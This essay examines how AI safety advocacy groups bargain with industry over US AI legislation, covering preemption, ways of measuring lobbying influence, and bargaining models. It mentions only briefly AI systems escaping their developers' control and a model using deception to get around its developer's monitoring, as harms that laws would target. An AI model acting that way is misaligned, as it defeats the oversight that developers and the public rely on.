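# AI safety advocacy and compromise: what bargaining with opponents wins and what it costs

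## AI safety groups, their aims and their opponents

AI safety advocacy tries to persuade governments to pass laws against the gravest harms that advanced artificial intelligence could cause, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Most of it comes from a few non-profit advocacy groups, which seek a public policy that brings their members and funders no special material benefit. Much of their work is aimed at the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. Their opponents are technology companies, investors, trade associations, and politicians who agree with those companies that strict rules would slow the industry down and help China. As of December 2026, neither side has obtained the federal law it wants, so safety groups keep having to choose between holding out for a strong law and negotiating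 a weaker or different one.

### What the groups ask for

AI safety groups' demands range from disclosure to prohibition, and most steps toward prohibition leave developers with a little less say over their models.

The mildest demand is a published safety plan. The law would make a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, write down how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. Statutes usually identify these companies by computing power or revenue. The Institute for Law & AI calls this demand "transparency". The developer still chooses what goes into the plan, but outsiders can read it and complain when the developer departs from it.

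Incident reporting rules also require developers to tell the government when something has gone wrong. For example, the *Advanced AI Framework* from Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, would give developers 15 days to report events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model's use of deception, outside a test, to get around its developer's monitoring.

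With outside audits, the developer is no longer the only judge of its own risks. In Anthropic's version, an evaluator with no financial interest in the company reads the full risk report, examines the models, and publishes any disagreement with the company's conclusions. How much this constrains a developer depends on who picks and pays the auditor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, raised that conflict of interest at a panel in December 2026. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said on the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

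Liability gives developers a financial reason to take care beforehand, because victims can sue if a model contributes to a disaster. Its place in the order is debatable, since unlimited liability for a catastrophe could frighten a company more than a yearly audit does, while a low cap might reduce liability to a minor business expense.

Anthropic offers lawmakers several designs for a power to block releases, which would give the state the final decision. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In a milder version, the agency would have to go to court first. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the two companies differ on this power because the evaluator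 in OpenAI's proposal could not stop a deployment.

The most restrictive aim is a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Under such a halt, no amount of testing would make a superintelligent system legal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

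A group's distinctive goal is one that its partners or opponents do not share. For AI safety groups, these goals now lie mostly in the upper part of the range. Safety plans and incident reports have become fairly ordinary. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, according to a June 2026 Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. A deal that keeps the plans but drops the audits may therefore remove the part that most needed the group's support.

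### The organisations

The safety groups differ in how far up that range they go and in what else they work on.

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023. ARI works on the protection of minors and consumers and on national security, as well as on the risk that powerful systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.
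- Encode grew out of a youth movement. Its leaders credit themselves with a part in passing two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and in defeating a federal moratorium on state AI rules.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, organised the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A sister organisation does its lobbying.
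- The Future of Life Institute published the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it followed this with a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it.
- ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and says so to lawmakers in those words. It reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. In Britain, by the count in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, over 110 lawmakers have joined its campaign.
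- Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson of ARI is a co-founder of the Public First network.

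The newest group on the industry side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and advocacy non-profits that started in late summer 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In its launch statement (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025), the network promised to oppose efforts that unduly constrain or delay AI development. It has separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. Its two leaders came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, which also reported that Meta was starting a separate super PAC in California. Older trade associations do the traditional lobbying, among them the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which Schruers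 heads, and the software industry's BSA.

These opponents do not all take the same position. OpenAI's president funds a network that fights regulation, while OpenAI itself proposes a system of outside evaluation. A company may oppose one clause but not another.

### Anthropic's double role

Anthropic is the hardest group to classify because it trains frontier models, so almost every rule described above would bind it, yet it also funds the campaign to pass such rules. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million to Public First Action. It said the organisation's aims included transparency of AI models and opposition to any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave a second $20 million later in the year, by which time it was calling transparency alone insufficient. It stated that neither gift may be used to influence an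 election, though a grant for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning.

Critics suspect that Anthropic supports regulation out of self-interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted fresh accusations that the company wants strict rules in order to lock in its own dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic replies that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself. The duties in its framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Start-ups would be exempt, which weakens the simplest form of the charge. But the rules could still favor some of the large companies they cover, because one that already publishes risk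 reports would pay less to comply than a rival that has to begin.

Anthropic's money both helps the safety groups and creates difficulties for them. When one developer calls strict rules bearable, other developers have a harder time calling them ruinous. But a funder with a commercial stake does not fit the usual idea of an advocacy group, and the duties Anthropic would place on developers stop short of a halt to superintelligence. A group that came to depend on such a funder might find it harder to press for a halt. The dependence on technology money also extends beyond Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* described both Public First and Leading the Future as promoters of AI with largely tech-industry backing.

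### Three kinds of bargaining

People often use the word "compromise" for three different kinds of deals. Suppose a safety group has written a federal bill under which frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo a yearly outside audit, and hold back any model that a federal agency judges too dangerous. The bill is twenty votes short of passing.

A group can find the votes it needs by conceding something to opponents. Suppose a trade association offers to drop its opposition to the bill if the group gives up the agency's power to block. Without that opposition, twenty wavering members would be free to vote yes. The group agrees, and the bill gains a majority but loses its strongest clause. This is compromise in the strict sense, because the group accepts a policy short of its aim in return for an opponent's consent.

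The group could instead trade with allies who have other priorities. An actors' union and a parents' organisation can deliver the same twenty votes. Neither objects to the blocking power or cares much about it. The union wants protection against digital copies of performers, the parents want age limits on companion chatbots, and the group promises to campaign for both. All three original clauses stay in the bill, but the group's staff spend months on matters they did not set out to change, and the longer bill attracts new opponents, perhaps film studios. If congressional leaders later demand cuts, the allies may give up the blocking power first.

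Encode works with such allies. Qureshi, introducing an interview with its founder, describes a coalition of family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Allies' demands can also conflict. Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that a pact with organised labour calls for a generally technology-sceptical, left-leaning message, which could put off the security officials whose support safety groups want after a serious misuse of AI. Leicht proposes a more varied movement, in which separate organisations court separate allies and the failure of one does less damage to the rest.

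The last option is to join opponents on a point where both sides already agree. The trade association and the safety group both want public money for better tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They sign a joint letter and Congress pays for the tests. Neither has given anything up, and the original bill is still twenty votes short. Contacts from the joint work might help later. But the association can also show legislators the letter as proof that it takes safety seriously, and argue that the audits are therefore unnecessary.

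Agreement of this kind is easiest when the partners only want to stop something. In December 2025, child-safety groups, figures from Donald Trump's political movement such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wingers including Sanders all opposed the same federal measure, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Groups can oppose a proposal for different reasons without trading concessions, but to write a law together they would have to agree on its contents.

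Because of these differences, a finding that broad alliances win more often is relevant to trading with the union and the parents, but it gives little reason to think that a group would benefit from giving the trade association the blocking clause.

### Why industry wants preemption

In practice the trade association would probably ask for more than the blocking clause. On AI, the American technology industry mainly wants Congress to pass preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that the network of that name tries to head off strict regulation mainly through a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) ranked no AI policy question above what the federal government will do and how that will fit with the new state laws.

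Preemption rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two general forms. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find implied preemption where federal rules fill a whole field, where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where a state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. An express clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a safety group that negotiates a narrow clause can lose more in court than it conceded in the talks. This is why Anthropic's framework would bar implied preemption.

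The effect of a preemption clause also depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because it overrides state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal one but allows stricter ones. Under a ceiling, states may not set stricter rules than the federal one.

Industry argues publicly that differing state AI laws are costly and confusing. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Schruers told the December panel that states could define AI products differently, that some online safety laws demand age checks while restricting the personal data needed to perform them, and that small businesses suffer most from such inconsistency. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate deserves caution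 because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI and it depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out. A ceiling would also help industry by closing off the state legislatures, where safety groups have won their frontier laws, though industry spokesmen stress this benefit less.

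Only Congress can enact preemption, but safety groups' opposition makes it harder to pass, and they can offer to drop that opposition in return for federal safety rules that reach developers in every state. They disagree about what to accept in return. Anthropic would accept preemption only under a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework, and only for the specific functions that the regime covers. Carson called the preemption in a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 a "generational mistake", although that draft contained transparency and auditing rules. Fiefia objected even to a federal proposal that limited preemption to three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," because states might want to pass new laws when a new risk appears. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would meet that objection, but it might leave companies with much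 the same patchwork of laws they have now, and so with little reason to make concessions for it.

Suppose the invented bill passes with its safety plans and audits, but without the blocking power and with a three-year bar on state laws about the same subjects. To judge whether the group bargained well, one would need to know whether the deal made passing any law more likely than holding out or finding other partners would have. One would also need to know whether the law still contains the group's distinctive goal, or only the parts its opponents could have accepted anyway.

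## How a group's influence on policy is measured

Judging whether a bargain worked requires estimating the group's influence, which is the difference its own actions made to the outcome. Nobody can observe influence directly, because nobody can see the law that would have passed if the group had acted differently. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) divides the ways of estimating it into three approaches: tracing the steps that led to a decision, asking well-informed people which groups had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Political scientists call the result of that comparison preference attainment.

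Every approach has the same difficulties. Groups lobby officials, campaign in public and help sympathetic politicians get into office, and governments may favor businesses without being asked because they want investment. A group may have shaped a law while officials were still drafting it, and so had no reason to lobby later. Groups also work against one another, and a group that ends up with a law it dislikes may have prevented a worse one.

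### Tracing a decision

Process tracing means reconstructing a single decision from documents, press reports and interviews. The researcher finds out what the group wanted, which officials it reached, how they responded, how much of the demand ended up in the law, and whether the group said it was satisfied. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's study of the part that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a forum of company heads, played in the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the European single market. Cowles credited the Round Table with influence because it had access to the main decision-makers, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and its campaign coincided with the revival of European integration. Each of these facts could also be true if governments already wanted the treaty, but a researcher with only one decision to explain can learn enough about other possible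 causes to test that explanation.

Process tracing tends to understate influence. Lobbying behind closed doors may leave no evidence, and a strict researcher who finds a gap in the chain of events may conclude that nothing happened there. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny being swayed. Researchers also lack a common standard for judging influence. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that fought off a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The study still rated the forum as not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Scholars also tend to pick decisions that caused a public fight, so their findings may not hold for others.

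### Asking who had influence

A simpler method is to survey groups about their own influence or that of their peers, or to ask outside experts to rate every group. Edgell and Thomson, for example, used a survey to assess the influence of British non-governmental organisations on the EU's farm policy. Respondents can consider every channel of influence, including undocumented private conversations.

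Groups and experts, however, report perceptions of influence. Dür notes that on European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the non-governmental organisations. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Experts may simply repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

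In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler used earlier interviews with 776 American lobbyists to compare the lobbyists' assessments of their own success with the outcomes of the 77 policy proposals discussed. When lobbyists had not got the outcome they preferred, they still said in 16% of answers that their client or organisation had achieved all its objectives, and in another 16% that it had achieved most of them. Some of these answers may have been accurate, since a lobbyist who opposed a bill mainly because of one clause could lose the vote and still get the clause removed. But lobbyists with high incomes, a home in Washington or experience in Congress tended to overrate their success, while those working for public interest groups tended to underrate theirs.

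If the same holds for AI, trade associations may overstate their influence and safety groups may understate theirs. But safety groups also have a reason to claim credit, because they need donors. Encode's account of its part in the California and New York laws is a self-assessment, so it needs support from bill drafts, votes or other people's accounts.

### Comparing the outcome with what groups wanted

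To measure preference attainment, researchers find out what each group wanted and check how close the outcome came. They don't need testimony about who persuaded whom. In one of Dür's examples, Christine Mahoney drew a random sample of people lobbying the EU, asked each which issue they had worked on most recently, and coded whether the outcome on the resulting 26 issues reflected each group's preferences. This method picks up the results of secret lobbying and works for large numbers of cases. It has become the dominant approach in the field, according to *Studying preference attainment using spatial models* (Vannoni and Dür, 2017).

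The main fault of measuring influence by whether a group got what it wanted is that the group may have done nothing to bring that about. It may have had public opinion or a stronger ally on its side. Researchers also have to rely on stated positions, and a group that expects to bargain has reason to ask for more than it wants. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a paper on the EU's consultations about AI regulation, suggests that business associations may amplify the concerns they express in public. Of the 857 submissions it draws on, 348 came with survey answers rating the sender's concern about safety and rights from 0 to 5. These answers help to check how a researcher or a language model interprets the text, but senders can exaggerate in surveys too.

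The measurement also depends on which aspects of a dispute researchers include. Vannoni and Dür give the example of the European ban on tobacco advertising. If they had looked only at how far the EU should intervene, the policy that would have applied without an agreement would have appeared much closer to what the tobacco industry wanted than it did when they included other aspects.

### Why the fallback matters

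Suppose policies fall on a scale from 0 (developers have no duties) to 100 (the strictest rule anyone proposes). The fallback, which applies if there is no agreement, is 10. Advocates want 90, industry wants 20, and the law that passes is at 40.

The simplest score measures only how close the law is to each group's aim, with 1 meaning complete success. On a policy scale of 0 to 100, the law is at 40, the advocates' aim is 90 and industry's is 20, so the advocates score 0.5 and industry 0.8. This score favors industry, but it ignores where policy would have been without the law. That position is 10. Measured from there, the advocates gained 30 of the 80 points they sought, while industry lost 10 because policy moved from 10 points away from its aim to 20.

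Neither score measures influence. If the law would have been at 30 without the advocates, perhaps because an accident had already alarmed legislators, then the advocates moved it 10 points, and the other 20 points of change would have happened anyway. Industry can also lose and still have influence. If the law would have been at 60 without industry's lobbying, industry moved it 20 points, twice as far as the advocates did.

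A distance score also favors groups that ask for little. Suppose the advocates had announced an aim of 50 and the law had still ended up at 40. Their distance score would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and they would have obtained 30 of the 40 points they sought instead of 30 of 80. The law and their gain of 30 points would be the same. A study that scores groups by distance, or by the share of their demands they obtained, can therefore make moderation look effective when the moderates changed only their own position. Dür suspects this kind of bias in a study of the 1992 climate convention that scored the United States, whose preferences were extreme, as substantially less influential than the EU or Japan.

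Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, used simulations and data on 112 disputed issues in EU legislation to test how much the choice of score matters. In interviews, officials of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had placed the groups' positions, the fallback and the outcome on a line from 0 to 100. Scores that included the fallback gave different results from scores that left it out, but the various ways of including it gave largely similar results. In the real data, improvement calculated as a difference correlated at only 0.54 with improvement calculated as a fraction, so points gained and share gained are not interchangeable.

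The same three researchers then used the data to ask who wins. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, analysed 1,043 appearances by 461 organisations. They calculated each group's success as the distance from its aim to the fallback, minus the distance from its aim to the outcome:

success = |aim − fallback| − |aim − outcome|

One of the issues was tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tighter limits, which was also the fallback and was scored 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres, which was scored 100. The law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official interviewed placed this outcome three quarters of the way towards the environmental groups' position.

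On the typical issue, the final law was closer to what business groups wanted than to what citizen groups wanted, so a score based on that distance would have favored business. When gains and losses are measured from the fallback, 65% of citizen groups gained more than five points and 12% lost more than five, compared with 39% and 44% of business groups.

As Dür and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that citizen groups had more influence, because the EU's institutions might have produced the same laws without any lobbying. The formula also limits how high defenders of the fallback can score. In 36% of the business cases, the group's aim was the fallback, so its best possible score was zero. When a proposal fails, the outcome equals the fallback and everyone scores zero, including the trade association that defeated it and the advocates who wrote it. The outcome equalled the fallback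 on 18 of the 112 EU issues, though officials had confirmed that the Commission's proposal would be withdrawn in only three of those cases. Scoring everyone zero is a more serious defect in Congress, where AI bills have so far stalled.

Dür and colleagues also measured influence only after the Commission had made a proposal, so they would have missed any success business had in keeping issues off the agenda. *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, published by The Loop, offers some evidence against such success in the EU. It describes a study of 56 policy issues, with interviews of 37 Commission officials and 148 interest representatives, in which citizen groups had the advantage at the agenda-setting stage too.

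Estimating the fallback, the policy that would result without a deal, takes judgement, and much of the dispute over preemption is about that estimate. For a federal AI law, the fallback includes state laws as well as current federal law. If Congress does nothing, three states keep their frontier safety laws and others may add stricter ones. Suppose the states would eventually have moved policy to 45, on a scale where higher numbers are closer to what the advocates want. A federal law at 40 that displaces the state laws would then leave the advocates 5 points worse off than no deal. Someone who put the fallback at 10 would count the same law as a gain of 30.

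### When the measures disagree

In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) applied several measures of influence to the same organisations. They surveyed 312 organisations with a stake in Swiss energy policy, asking each to rate its own influence on a six-point scale and to list the organisations it considered influential. An organisation's reputation score was the number of times others named it. To measure preference attainment, the researchers took 44 items from official consultations on two energy and climate bills and checked whether parliament's final text matched what each organisation had asked for.

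Organisations' ratings of their own influence agreed modestly with their reputations for influence. Reputation showed no common trend with preference attainment, which is whether an organisation got what it asked for. Organisations got what they asked for in 61% of the observations, yet more than half of them were never named as influential by anyone else.

The relationship between money and influence depended on the measure. Oeri and colleagues sorted political budgets into seven steps. Each step up was associated with a self-rating about 0.23 points higher and more mentions by others, but also with roughly 5% lower odds of getting any given preference. One possible explanation is that wealthy organisations had already shaped the first drafts, so parliament could only take things away from them. Another is that they spent more on public campaigns, which may have been less effective. Because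 the survey covered only one point in time, it cannot show which explanation is right, or whether money bought influence or influential organisations attracted money.

Some groups also get the policies they want with little lobbying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. It covered pandemic and other policy, and included organisations that lobbied little or not at all. Larger organisations reported that policy matched their preferences more closely, even when they lobbied little. On pandemic policy, business groups and economically important sectors also had an advantage. The paper interprets this as structural power, meaning decision-makers automatically favour some economically important interests. Since the leaders judged their own success, part of the difference could reflect the overconfidence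 that Lyons and colleagues found among high-status lobbyists.

If structural power works the same way on AI, a law close to the developers' wishes is weak evidence that their lobbyists were effective, because legislators who fear losing investment might have written it without being lobbied. Structural power could also make a compromise less effective. A safety group that makes a concession to win a trade association's consent assumes that the association's opposition was holding back votes. If the undecided legislators were protecting the industry on their own initiative, the group may make its concession and still not get the votes.

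Dür recommends combining methods, because process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. This helps when the results agree. When they conflict, as in Switzerland, an average would mean little, and the researcher has to find out why they differ. Statistical work is also getting better at accounting for rivalry between lobbyists. Egerod and Junk produced the first estimates of how opponents' lobbying affects a group's success, using spatial econometrics, which allows one actor's result to depend on what others do.

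### Why "the bill passed" is a poor measure

Whether a bill passed is easy to check, and a group can cite it in a fundraising letter. But it is close to useless as a measure of success for a group that compromised, because concessions make a bill more likely to pass while reducing what it would achieve, and counting bills records only the first effect. The group in the invented example could have given up the audits along with the blocking power and won by a wider margin, and its safest strategy by this measure would be to adopt the trade association's own bill.

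Counting bills also treats a law that is worse than the group's fallback as a win, and it leaves out successful efforts to block a bill. When AI safety groups and their unlikely allies opposed federal preemption in December 2025, for example, they wanted nothing to pass.

Lobbyists do not equate getting their preferred outcome with full success. In the data that Lyons and colleagues used, only 36% of answers claimed full success when the preferred outcome had come about, and 17% reported achieving few or none of their objectives. Dür points out that a group that wins on 20% of issues may be very influential if those are the ones it cares about. Conversely, a safety group could keep four clauses out of five and still have little influence, if its opponents would have accepted those four anyway.

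### Scoring a law provision by provision

Splitting the law into provisions and scoring each one is more informative. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence* does this in a study of Italy's professional orders, the bodies that represent and regulate professions such as law. In 2006 the Italian government issued a decree that abolished minimum fees, let professionals advertise and form companies, and ended notaries' commissions on car sales. Parliament then softened it. Twelve academics rated how much each change departed from the existing rules, from 0.25 for an insignificant innovation to 1 for a very significant one. The study added up the ratings for the decree and for the final law, then calculated the drop as a percentage of the decree's total. It took the result, 46.1%, as the orders' influence, which assumes that the orders caused everything parliament removed.

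The study also argues that only defenders of existing rules can receive such a score, because groups that want change may inflate their demands. The objection is weaker if one counts points gained from the fallback, since an inflated demand that fails adds nothing to the gain. The method can then be adapted to a safety group that compromised:

1. Before the final talks, list the provisions the group wants, along with any existing advantage that its opponents want to remove, such as the states' freedom to pass stricter laws. Dated testimony, letters and drafts are the best sources.
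2. Mark each provision as distinctive or shared. It is shared if the main opponents had publicly accepted it before the deal.
3. Divide 100 points of weight among the provisions according to their importance. Outside experts should do this, or the group should do it before it knows the result.
4. Score each provision from 0 (absent) to 1 (everything the group wanted), once for the fallback and once for the law.
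5. Multiply each change by its weight, and add up the distinctive and the shared provisions separately.

The table applies this to the invented federal bill as passed, with its three-year bar on state laws. All the numbers are made up. The fallback for safety plans is 0.6 because some states already require them.

| Provision | Type | Weight | Fallback | Law | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Shared | 15 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +6 |
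| Yearly outside audits | Distinctive | 30 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +24 |
| Agency power to block models | Distinctive | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States free to pass stricter laws | Distinctive | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −12 |

The group gained all 6 points available on its shared goal, but only 12 of the 59 available on its distinctive goals. Suppose that, late in the talks, the audit clause changes so that developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the clause's score drops to 0.4. The distinctive total falls to −6 while the shared total stays at +6. A single combined score would be zero and would not show that the group had exchanged its own goals for one that its opponents already accepted.

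To estimate influence instead of gain, one compares the deal with the law that would probably have passed without the group, rather than with the fallback. If nothing would have passed, the original deal still scores +12 on distinctive goals. If the industry would have passed its own bill, with safety plans, no audits and a permanent bar on state laws, the same deal scores +38. The safety plans add nothing to that score because they would have passed anyway. A group's leaders and its critics can therefore agree about every clause of a law and still disagree about whether the group bargained well. Vote counts and successive drafts, the usual material of process tracing, are the best evidence about which alternative was realistic. Where they leave doubt, giving both figures is more honest than choosing one.

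The scores also depend on other judgements. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed forms of outside evaluation, so whether audits count as distinctive depends on which opponents a group is facing. A three-year bar on state laws might be scored 0.4 if AI develops slowly, but close to 0 if the most dangerous systems arrive within those three years. Adding the provisions together also assumes that each one's value doesn't depend on the others, yet an audit that finds a serious danger is worth much less if no agency can act on it.

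## What bargaining theory predicts

Scoring a law clause by clause shows what a group won, but to judge the bargain we also need some idea of what it could have won. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of bargaining, though not with AI in mind. The models leave out most of politics, but they show what a group should find out before it concedes anything.

### Sharing the gain from a deal

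Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two parties should each expect from a chance to cooperate. Give each side a number for how much it values every possible agreement, and another for how much it values having none. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(value to A − A's fallback) × (value to B − B's fallback)

Each bracket is one side's gain over no deal. The product tends to be higher when neither gain is small. Two gains of 25 multiply to 625, but gains of 40 and 10 multiply to only 400. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. The parties never settle on one agreement when another would be better for both. If their situations are interchangeable, they gain equally. The result stays the same if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if either side's values are expressed in different units.

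Suppose a federal AI law that combined safety duties with preemption would create 100 points of value for advocates and industry to share. Having no federal law is worth 20 points to the advocates and 30 to industry, so a deal adds 50. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when they split those 50 points equally, which leaves the advocates with 45. Now suppose more states pass strict laws, so that having no deal is worth 40 to the advocates and only 20 to industry. A deal then adds 40 points, and an equal split leaves the advocates with 60. They get 15 more points because their fallback improved and industry's got worse, not because they negotiated better.

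These points measure value to each side, not positions on a policy line. If the fallback lies between the two sides' aims on a single line, no bargain can please both, because moving towards one aim means moving away from the other. For both to gain, the deal must include something they value differently. In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack 5, largely because the pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In an AI deal, national uniformity might likewise be worth much more to one side than to the other, but only if federal duties replace most of what the states would have done.

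A dispute over genetically modified food looks much like this. Dodyk's *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions* recounts how food and biotechnology companies warned Congress about a patchwork of state labelling rules and backed a 2015 bill that would have blocked mandatory labels. After it failed, they supported a 2016 law that required disclosure nationwide under a very lax standard. The threat of state rules may have moved the industry from voluntary to mandatory disclosure, but it did not produce a strict law.

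Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, which is rarely true in Congress. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that different conditions lead to a different solution, so the 45 is only an illustration. The advice to improve one's fallback is more robust than the exact split. The fallback can also change, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which the parties can make threats. A strict bill moving through a state legislature and a super PAC's money are both threats of this kind.

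### Who writes the proposal

Often one side drafts a text and everyone else can only vote yes or no. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this with local spending votes. An official, such as a school superintendent, acts as the "agenda setter" and proposes a budget. If voters reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect. Voters accept any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so the official proposes the largest one that a majority will accept.

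On the 0-to-100 policy line, suppose the fallback is 10 and the legislator whose vote decides the matter wants 40. This legislator will accept anything from 10 to 70, since 70 is as far from 40 as the fallback is. Advocates who want 90 can get 70 if they control the text. An industry that wants 20 gets 20 if it controls the text. The law differs by 50 points depending only on who controls the text.

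If state laws raise the fallback to 30, the legislator accepts only proposals between 30 and 50. Industry can no longer get a law below 30, but advocates who write the proposal can get only 50 instead of 70. A fallback that the deciding voter dislikes helps whoever writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one. They proposed a test in Oregon, where school districts that lost a budget vote fell back on a limit tied to their 1916 spending. If the model is right, districts with a low 1916 figure should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one.

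By the same reasoning, the split of the 100 points depends on who can make a final offer that the other side must accept or reject. If industry could, it could give the advocates barely more than their fallback of 20. If the advocates could, they could get almost 70, leaving industry with little more than its fallback of 30. Nash's solution gives the advocates 45, halfway between 20 and 70. A group whose consent nobody needs might not get even the 20, since others could pass a law without it.

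Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, no rival proposals, no vote-trading and an agenda setter who knows what every voter wants. Congress allows amendments and vote-trading, which should weaken the setter. But *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that the agendas Congress actually uses give more influence over outcomes than earlier theory suggested, even when legislators vote strategically. A safety group may therefore gain more by finding a committee chair who will start from its draft than by winning several concessions on someone else's.

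### A deal now or a later one

Suppose industry offers the advocates the 45-point deal today and will withdraw it if they refuse. The advocates believe that further state laws could bring them the 60-point deal in a year or two. If they turn out to be wrong, Congress passes nothing and they keep a fallback worth 20. Let *p* be the probability of getting the later deal. Waiting is then worth

60*p* + 20(1 − *p*)

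and this exceeds 45 only if *p* is above 25/40, or 0.625. Advocates who give the better deal even odds should accept the one on offer.

Failure may also leave them worse off than they are now. A new majority could pass industry's own bill, with a bar on state laws and few federal duties, worth only 5 to the advocates. Waiting is then worth 60*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 40/55, or about 0.73. In general, waiting pays if

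*p* > (today's deal − failure) / (later deal − failure)

Two members of the same group can therefore agree on how good the current and later deals are, and on how likely the later one is, but still disagree about whether to wait. One may expect deadlock if the later deal never comes, while the other expects a hostile law. If industry's offer will still be there next year, this calculation doesn't apply, and the group loses only time by refusing.

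But AI systems may do harm during the delay that today's deal would have prevented. If the advocates value that harm at 5 points, waiting is worth 5 points less whether or not it succeeds. With a fallback of 20, the threshold rises from 0.625 to 0.75. At 15 points of harm it reaches 1, so waiting is no better than settling even if a better deal is certain. People who expect dangerous systems soon should therefore be more willing to settle, provided that the law on offer would actually reduce the danger. A law that only requires companies to publish plans they already publish would prevent almost no harm, so little would be lost by waiting.

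The calculation also assumes that today's deal is permanent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a later Congress repeals the safety duties and keeps the bar on state laws, leaving the advocates with 5. Today's deal is then worth 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 5 = 33, and waiting is better once *p* exceeds 0.325. If the later deal carries the same risk, it is worth 43.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.55. A modest risk of repeal can matter more than the points the two sides spend weeks negotiating.

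### When agreement between unlike groups is informative

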